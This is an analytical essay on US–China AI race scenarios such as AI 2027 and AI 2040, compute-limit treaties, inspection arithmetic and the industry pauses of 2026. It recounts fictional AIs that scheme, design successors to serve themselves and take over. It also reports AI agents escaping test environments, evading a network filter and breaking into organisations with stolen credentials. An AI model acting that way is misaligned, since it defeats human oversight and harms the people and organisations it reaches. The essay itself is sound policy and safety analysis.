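In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. In November 2027, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president not to stop while America is winning. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute, and officials nearly always approve what it recommends.

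The slowdown ending starts when the committee takes the small technical step of locking the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers then question isolated older versions of Agent-4, whose answers contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, thinks in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

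OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To regain it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the projects of five trailing American companies. Their leaders agree to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain in exchange for a role in the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues give control of the enlarged project to five to ten executives and five to ten officials. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute. By February 2028, its AI speeds up research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's by a factor of 150.

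Both endings include a US-China deal that is enforced in much the same way. The two countries' AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, to carry out the agreement. In the slowdown ending, its first priority is to enforce the treaty, and the AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace under international monitoring. The inspectors don't need to find every chip, because a government that broke the deal after replacing 30 per cent of its chips would have to fight Consensus-1 on those chips as well as its rival.

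| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls OpenBrain's compute | Agent-5, with formal human approval | A committee of executives and officials |
| Date of the deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| AIs that design it | Both misaligned | American AI aligned, Chinese AI misaligned |
| Enforcement | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs, on chips that run nothing else |
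| Result | Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 | Most people prosper, and China's government falls around 2030 |

The treaty fails to save people in the race ending even though both sides comply with it. Inspectors can confirm that the new chips run Consensus-1, but they can't tell that its designers built it to serve themselves. In the slowdown ending, the American AI does work for its committee and accurately reports the secret negotiations to the White House. The AI Futures Project adds that China's AI is less capable and has less compute, so the United States gets favourable terms. China's AI accepts resources in space and betrays its own government, which later falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs planned.

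A scenario writer should therefore be careful about using *AI 2027* as evidence for treaties. The humans in it never reach a binding agreement before superintelligence arrives. When diplomats consider one in December 2027, both countries have already worked on inspection technology, but neither wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the inspections enough to sign. The slowdown ending also depends on alignment work succeeding, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call an optimistic assumption.

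### Three compute policies from similar premises

The diplomacy in *AI 2027* rests on the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a country that expects to come second therefore has a strong incentive to act before it loses, perhaps by striking the leader's data centres or by seeking a deal. Writers who accept roughly this picture have recommended three very different policies for compute.

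#### Keep the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* presents the race as one that democracies must win to survive and that China could still win. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, AI as capable as humans would speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence about a year later. If China built superintelligence first, it might create a lasting totalitarian world regime. American safety work would also achieve little if China could steal the model weights. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to secure its laboratories and keep its data centres at home, powered by natural gas if necessary. He values a long lead partly because it would give the leader time to work on safety.

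Export controls fit this policy and have had some effect. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of the controls. But they have gaps. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. The controls also don't prevent distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

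Supporters can reply that these gaps call for better enforcement. A more serious objection is that a lead brings safety only if the leader is willing to use it up by slowing down. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the American lead grows to three months, and OpenBrain treats this as a reason to continue. A growing lead also gives China more reason to attack. In the slowdown ending, China considers war because it fears that the American lead will become insurmountable.

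Aschenbrenner also assumed that Washington would treat AI as a security emergency. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit that assumption. He considers Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. This gives him a financial interest in people believing the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

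#### Threaten sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no country could safely try to pull far ahead in AI. Its rivals would see the attempt as a threat to their survival and sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Each state knows this, so none tries. The three call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. *AI 2040* includes its own version of this mutual vulnerability.

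The deterrence policy depends on data centres being easy to find and damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke sabotage and how that sabotage would escalate, and to build large AI data centres away from cities. They also want tight control over chips and model weights, to keep both from terrorists.

The threat works only if the weaker side can carry it out, and in *AI 2027* sabotage mainly helps the stronger side. By February 2028, American attacks and the precautions they force on China slow DeepCent's progress by 40 per cent, while OpenBrain has enough compute to absorb much of the harm done to it. If DeepCent's multiplier of 150 doesn't already include this slowdown, its real multiplier is 90, and OpenBrain is working 2.2 times as fast as DeepCent instead of 1.3 times. Kokotajlo and colleagues are guessing about cyberwarfare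 and may be wrong, but their scenario shows that mutual vulnerability can't be assumed. China could still attack physically, but with a much greater risk of war.

Sabotage also requires each side to know when the other has gone too far. This is harder to detect than a nuclear test, because algorithms can improve on computers that were already running. In *AI 2027*, even America's closest allies don't know what OpenBrain has built. A state relying on sabotage might attack too late, or attack a project that was less advanced than it feared.

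#### Agree on verified limits

A mutual limit gives both sides time for safety work without either having to count on staying ahead. As with North and South, each needs to see that the other is being careful. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of a country's former compute could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. Small violations would matter little in the short run, but in the long run the side that was better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage.

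The hardest problem is telling permitted work from forbidden work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a broader objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so effective inspection would expose military and commercial secrets.

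Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies would require military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets and government contracts. This might make military AI easier to monitor, but it wouldn't address *AI 2027*'s main danger, because Agent-4, a research system inside a private company, becomes dangerous before the armed forces adopt its successor.

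Anthropic has also proposed a conditional pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, with effective checks, so both the United States and China would need to take part. The analysis also treats the proposal as part of the company's broader strategy, which includes defence work and cybersecurity. Some Chinese readers may therefore see an American safety proposal as another competitive move.

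### Are two states racing to superintelligence?

The case for each of these policies is weaker if one of the two governments isn't trying to build superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that American writers and officials have overstated the race. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to dominate the world by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most work.

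China's published plans give him some support. The "AI Plus" plan, which its State Council issued in August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Its targets are for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but it sets no date for AGI. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but according to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect China's own chip industry. Beijing would probably have let them buy the chip if it expected the next year to decide everything.

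Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and its chief executive said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards in 2026 to use for AI. The companies are competing hard, whether or not the state shares their goal. A public plan wouldn't mention a secret project. Beijing may also be refusing American chips because it expects a long race and wants to be self-sufficient.

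American officials talk about a race much more openly. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that China was six to nine months behind and that every month counted. Yet Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Selling advanced chips to a rival makes sense if the aim is market share, but not if a lead of a few months will decide who controls the world.

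In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and the United States repeatedly tightens its export controls. Neither government had acted that way by late 2026. They could still change course, since China's leader in the story is also slow to embrace AI, but a scenario starting from late 2026 should explain why they would.

How rivals behave also depends on what they are racing for. The RAND and Perry World House essays do not share a definition of a race, and their editors cite an article that identifies five races between the United States and China. A country can lead in building models but fall behind in using them. The pressure to be less cautious is greatest if whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage, and the essays disagree about whether they would.

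James Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would need to destroy nearly all its weapons in one untested attack, while the rival could use decoys, isolate its systems from networks and find other means of delivery. As long as the rival kept some weapons, even a state with a huge economic and military advantage couldn't safely invade it. If both governments believed this, they would see finishing second as damaging but survivable, and would have less reason to rush or sabotage each other. Fearon worries more about AGI helping small groups to build weapons of mass destruction or to subvert societies. Neither ending of *AI 2027* depends on a disarming nuclear strike, so his argument gives little reason to worry less about a misaligned AI.

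Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. If one government thinks its rival is about to gain a disarming first strike, it may attack first even if such a strike is impossible. To prevent this, he suggests protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation or offering rewards such as transparency and shared technology. In *AI 2027* both sides harden their data centres and make military threats, but they offer almost no rewards until the AIs negotiate. Threats of retaliation are also less effective against covert sabotage, because a country can't easily punish it without knowing who did it.

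Even if a race exists, a faster one could be more or less stable. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long one in which governments can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. The collection's editors recognise that much depends on whether competitors would stay open under pressure. Kreps's argument holds only if they reveal more as the stakes rise, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain and the government reveal less.

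### Can race stories cause races?

Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that talk of a race can help to create one. With the payoffs in the North and South example, North should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that South will be careful too. Suppose North's estimate starts at 75 per cent, where caution is worth 3 and rushing 2.75. If a vivid story about South's ambitions lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, caution is worth 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so North rushes, although South hasn't changed its behaviour. When South notices, it has good reason to rush as well, which makes the story seem accurate.

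It is much harder to show that any particular story has had this effect. American calls for a race are older than *AI 2027*. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Situational Awareness* appeared a few months before that report. Vance, who read *AI 2027*, wondered in a May 2025 interview with Douthat whether China would keep going if the United States paused. But he could already have had that concern, and the story's race ending is a warning against acting on it.

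Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They say OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and they invite both companies to publish their own scenarios.

This answers the charge that they endorse a race, but readers can still take a warning as proof that the rival is already racing, whatever its writers intended. But keeping quiet about a real danger would leave governments less prepared. A writer can make this misreading less likely by giving the rival's actual stated aims, marking where the story departs from them, and including a branch in which the rival isn't racing. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China centralises and falls behind, so neither shows what the United States would do if China had other priorities.

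### The company pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the assumption that leading companies never slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped an internal test environment, reached the internet through an unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition for an international system that could slow development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of those he had spoken to didn't want a pause yet, only the option of one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus in the industry that progress might soon have to slow, but that any company that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals.

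OpenAI did pause some of its work unilaterally. Axios reported in August that the company had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date, saying it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October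 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

Anthropic's interruption came after its own models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, incidents it disclosed in July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

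Rivals did not stop when OpenAI paused in September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, within a week. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. Anthropic had already weakened its own commitment to pausing in February. According to Semafor, it would no longer promise to pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

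These pauses disprove the claim that leaders never slow down, but they are weak evidence of how the committee in *AI 2027* would vote. OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to actual break-ins and escapes, while the committee has only ambiguous signs from inside a laboratory. The pauses of known length also lasted only weeks and covered part of each company's work, so other research could continue, whereas shutting down Agent-4 would mean giving up the company's best researcher.

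Close competition among American companies would make a longer pause harder. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, a situation the group thought closer to the state of the industry in early 2026 than a single dominant company. A two-week pause that stopped all progress would use up a quarter of the two-month lead over DeepCent in *AI 2027*, but half of a one-month lead over an American rival.

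A scenario written after these events could have the leader pause work for a few weeks after a public accident, then branch when it decides whether to resume. Its rivals would have kept working in the meantime, and the evidence that the new safeguards were good enough might be as ambiguous as the evidence against Agent-4.

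## Working out what an agreement would have to detect

A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. A joint pause avoids this only if each side would discover a violation while there was still time to respond. A race scenario can be turned into a specification for such an agreement, because it supplies three quantities:

- The capability to prevent. In *AI 2027* events slip out of human control after AI takes over most AI research, so an agreement based on that story would have to stop AI before then.
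- The compute that this capability needs. In Dean's forecast, the two largest training runs before that point take 4 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so 10²⁸ is a reasonable round figure.
- The warning time, meaning how long governments need to notice a violation, confirm it and stop it.

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to reach the forbidden capability with the chips it can hide or seize. The agreement has to keep hidden compute low enough that breakout time is longer than warning time.

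### Breakout arithmetic

The time needed for a training run is

time = FLOP needed / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Suppose the world has 100 million H100e and a violator hides 1.5 per cent of them, or 1.5 million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about 190 days. If intelligence services take four months to notice the project, governments have about 70 days left.

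The same formula gives the number of chips that can go undetected without the agreement failing. Hidden compute must stay below about 790,000 H100e if governments need a year from the start of a violation, or about 400,000 if they need two.

Untracked chips already exist on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China, with a range extending to 1.6 million. A project that held all of these chips could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about 14 months at the median estimate, or in six months at the top of the range. Nobody has shown that one project holds them all, so these times are a lower limit. But indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000 of the chips, which suggests more than half of the smuggling has left no public trace.

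A government could also break the agreement openly by seizing declared chips on its own territory. With 10 million H100e, a tenth of the imagined world total, it would need only 29 days. Inspectors would notice the seizure at once but couldn't prevent it.

The formula covers only training. Someone who has kept a copy of a dangerous model's weights needs no training time and can run the model on even a small stock of chips. An agreement signed before anyone trains such a model is therefore much easier to check than one signed afterwards.

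### The agreement drafted at MIRI

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It includes a full 15-article treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits.

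The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't apply that definition before a training run, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do. So the draft limits compute instead, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
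|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ban's threshold of 10²⁴, and the 10²⁸ in the breakout example is 10,000 times the threshold. The MIRI researchers set it low because they don't know how large a run must be to become dangerous, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. Further training has a lower limit because 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, and a treaty can't recall them, but it can try to stop people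 from improving them much.

#### Small clusters and consolidation

A limit on training runs is useful only if inspectors know about the chips that could perform them. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100e without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100e reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the threshold for approval by accident, and a violator using an unmonitored cluster would need years to complete a banned run.

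The MIRI researchers calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and the faster 8-bit precision. A violator would presumably use the fastest method that worked, so their figures are safer for setting a limit. The limit also depends on owners of small clusters not combining them, which is one reason the draft bans research into training across many unmonitored sites.

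Each country would have 120 days to bring every larger cluster into a declared, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction, so that an owner could not report chips as broken and repair them later. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

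An appendix sets out how quickly governments should register clusters of each size.

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40%, 16-bit | Time on MIRI's assumptions | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 290 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

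The targets follow the third column closely, so governments would register most clusters just before they could complete a banned run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, but governments already know where most of those are. The MIRI researchers think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest, which looks more realistic.

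#### Enforcement

A country that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the Executive Council approves an inspection, the host must open the suspected site within 24 hours. These steps take up little of the warning time. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show what was inside the building.

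If persuasion fails, the draft provides for trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and then for "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. A state that takes such action must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate.

The MIRI researchers cite precedents such as the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Military enforcement against China or the United States would be far more dangerous, and a government might not be deterred if it doubted that its rival would take the risk.

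A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. That works only if the member cooperates, since a government that seized its chips instead could break out of the agreement in weeks. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that keeping chips shortens breakout time. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter time so that people can keep using existing AI.

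### How better algorithms erode a threshold

The MIRI draft cites a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 in five years, so a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹.

This affects every part of the specification. The five-year run on 16 H100e would take 20 months if it started one year later, 67 days if it started three years later and about a week if it started five years later. After a little over four years, a developer could train the equivalent of today's banned model with less than 10²² FLOP, which requires no approval. Larger hidden projects would gain in the same way. For a capability that originally took 10²⁸ FLOP, inspectors could at first miss 790,000 H100e and still keep breakout time at one year, but five years later they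 could miss only about 3,300.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. Governments can plan for a steady decline, but a jump could make a threshold outdated before anyone outside the project knew about the advance.

One response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The technical body would test models trained under supervision to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would therefore have to agree to every permanent cut, and each cut would affect more of their own companies and universities.

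Lower limits also require much closer surveillance. To keep pace with threefold yearly gains, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100e to about a fifteenth of a single H100 after five years, which is within the range of a home computer. The MIRI researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and consider doing so morally undesirable in any case. Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that once university-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a reliable deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

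The other response is to slow the research. The MIRI draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. It would still permit research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. The researchers estimate that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

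A ban like this would limit scientific freedom and block some useful discoveries. The lists of researchers could also help an authoritarian government control them. The MIRI researchers accept these drawbacks because they think the uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They also concede that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. But an imperfect ban could still slow progress. If each halving of the compute needed took twice as long, that compute would fall about 16-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

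Readers argued about secrecy in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*. One wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced machine-learning knowledge, because an efficient enough algorithm would make limits on data centres useless. The project replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, though it was open to stricter rules if governments were willing and there was a way to reduce that harm. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. A research ban avoids this problem only if it prevents the discovery, because keeping a discovery secret still leaves the two strongest potential violators with the method.

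### What random checks can find

At declared sites, operators would keep records of what their chips had computed, and inspectors could check some of them, for example by repeating the work. They wouldn't need to check everything. If a fraction *f* of the records conceal a violation and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of records contain a violation, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. This holds whether the site has 100,000 records or 100 million. If a fraction *f* of records contain a violation, a 95 per cent chance of finding one takes about 3/*f* checks, so finding a violation present in 0.1 per cent of records takes about 3,000.

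A banned run can be a very small part of a large site's work. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100e perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than 0.1 per cent of that. If each record covers the same amount of computation, 300 random checks would have about a 21 per cent chance of finding the run, and a 95 per cent chance would take nearly 3,800 checks. A lower threshold would require more checks, because the smallest banned run would be a smaller share of the work.

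The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only half of the false records they examine, 300 checks in the 1 per cent case give 78 per cent confidence instead of 95. The formula further requires that the operator cannot predict or influence which records the inspectors choose.

Random checks can't detect undeclared chips. A hidden data centre contributes no records, so *f* is zero for the records that inspectors hold, and no number of checks would reveal it. Counting the chips at declared sites helps only if inspectors also know how many chips the country should have. They need factory and sales records to establish that total, and other evidence to locate any missing chips.

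The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If one of 1,000 suspicious buildings contained a hidden site, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. They would therefore need good leads, and which leads are useful depends on the size of the site. The draft rates satellite images and electricity use as very useful for sites of 10,000 H100e or more. For small sites, inspectors would rely more on evidence from sales records, the black market and whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum.

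A longer project is also more likely to be discovered. If intelligence services have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden site, a project that needs 190 days would escape them 89 per cent of the time, while one that needs ten years would escape 11 per cent of the time. Reducing the number of hidden chips therefore both slows the project and makes it more likely to be found before it finishes.

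### Estimating a covert project

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. A supplement, *Covert AI Projects*, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently, and that the United States also carried out its side well. The estimate covers what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might still strongly suspect one.

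In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the chips later. The covert project in one branch of the story has about 500,000. In Alexander's summary, inspectors trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

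| Hidden chips (H100e) | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4 years |
| 500,000 | 19 months |
| 1.5 million | 190 days |
| 2.8 million | 100 days |

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would nevertheless need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in capability that follows when AI does its own research. One run of 10²⁸ FLOP might produce a strong AI researcher, but the project would still have to improve on it through many experiments, which also need chips. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute, or 100 million H100e, goes to AI research, which is 200 times what a covert project with 500,000 H100e would have.

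How much this slows the project depends on how closely research speed follows compute. The poll of six safety researchers about working with a tenth of their compute gives a rough estimate. The table shows how long a hidden project would need to match one year of research by the open industry, assuming each further tenfold cut has the same effect. It uses the researchers' median answer, their lowest, and the 40 per cent that Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted.

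| Speed with a tenth of the compute | 500,000 hidden H100e | 1.5 million hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| 40% | 8 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 41 years | 19 years |

These figures are only illustrative, because they extrapolate from a poll about a tenfold cut to cuts of 67 and 200 times. The assumption about how much research depends on compute affects them more than the number of hidden chips does. Tripling the chips shortens the middle estimate from eight years to five, while using the poll's median answer instead of its lowest shortens the time for 500,000 chips from 41 years to three. Without the deal in *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, only about a year after the deal's date. A breakout time of more than a decade is therefore plausible if research depends heavily on compute, but doubtful if clever researchers can do without most of it.

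The table also assumes that the hidden project makes all its own discoveries. In *AI 2040*, companies have to publish their research, so a covert team could copy each new algorithm, but not the chips. This is largely why the plan holds back algorithmic progress but lets the world's compute grow, so that a fixed hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total. If open research continued to cut the compute needed threefold each year, 500,000 hidden H100e could do as much after five years as 120 million could at the start.

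Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the supplement, and the group still describes its uncertainty as substantial. It thinks a project as large as the one in the story would very probably be discovered. It is even more confident about detection in 2040, because by then the story includes reliable lie detectors and ways to inspect AI work without exposing secrets. Neither existed in that form in 2026, so a government deciding whether to sign should give more weight to the early years, when inspectors would have to work without them.

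Breakout time also depends on when the agreement starts. The AI Futures Project considers the risk from covert projects manageable if the deal begins a year before AI can automate coding, and much more worrying if it begins once AI is already speeding up research dramatically. By then a violator could keep a copy of an AI that does research, and would not need to train one. Under the assumptions in Dean's forecast, 500,000 H100e could run about 2 million copies at once, each at about four times human speed, though few chips would be left for their experiments.

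## Writing an agreement into a scenario: AI 2040's Plan A and its rivals

Besides finding hidden chips, the members of an agreement have to decide what people may do with the chips that inspectors can see, and for how long. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out one set of terms year by year, called Plan A. In Plan A, the United States and China halt new training in 2029, restart it under joint supervision, and require companies to publish their research. They hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s and allow superintelligence in 2040.

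### What the scenario recommends and what it predicts

The project recommends the deal and predicts its effects, but it also assumes, for the sake of the story, that the American government chooses well throughout. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that other governments behave naturally and try to thwart the United States when they have reason to. The scenario therefore predicts that China would accept the deal, but only assumes that the United States would offer it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he gives Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening and sees a roughly 15 per cent risk of catastrophe even if it does.

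Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, objects that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which the team included for realism. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that many people had this trouble. Ngo suggested removing the dates altogether. The plan doesn't recommend either its first date, 2029, or its last, 2040. The project set the deal in 2029 because a story needs a concrete timeline, but it would like a deal soon. Alexander says that superintelligence follows quickly after 2040 only for narrative flow, and that if the AIs of the time needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them that long.

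The first date may be too late. In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before AI would have automated AI research. But if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast has it, anyone violating the deal in 2029 might already have a copy of one.

### From the deal to superintelligence

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States offers China a deal. China shares some of the American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie is in its interest.

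| Period | What developers may do | What the two governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Run existing models but train no new ones | Declare their chips, control new supply, move chips to inspected sites |
| After long negotiations | Train again if they publish their research | Watch one another's projects and ban methods they consider too dangerous |
| Early 2030s | Train better models up to a shared ceiling | Raise the ceiling at the same time and rate |
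| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Run AI at about the level of top human experts | Use it to work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Build superintelligence | Give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear launches |

The governments order the few companies that design and make chips to supply new ones only to licensed customers, and both sides send auditors to the factories. They trace older chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country can inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for these sites to take a year or two to develop.

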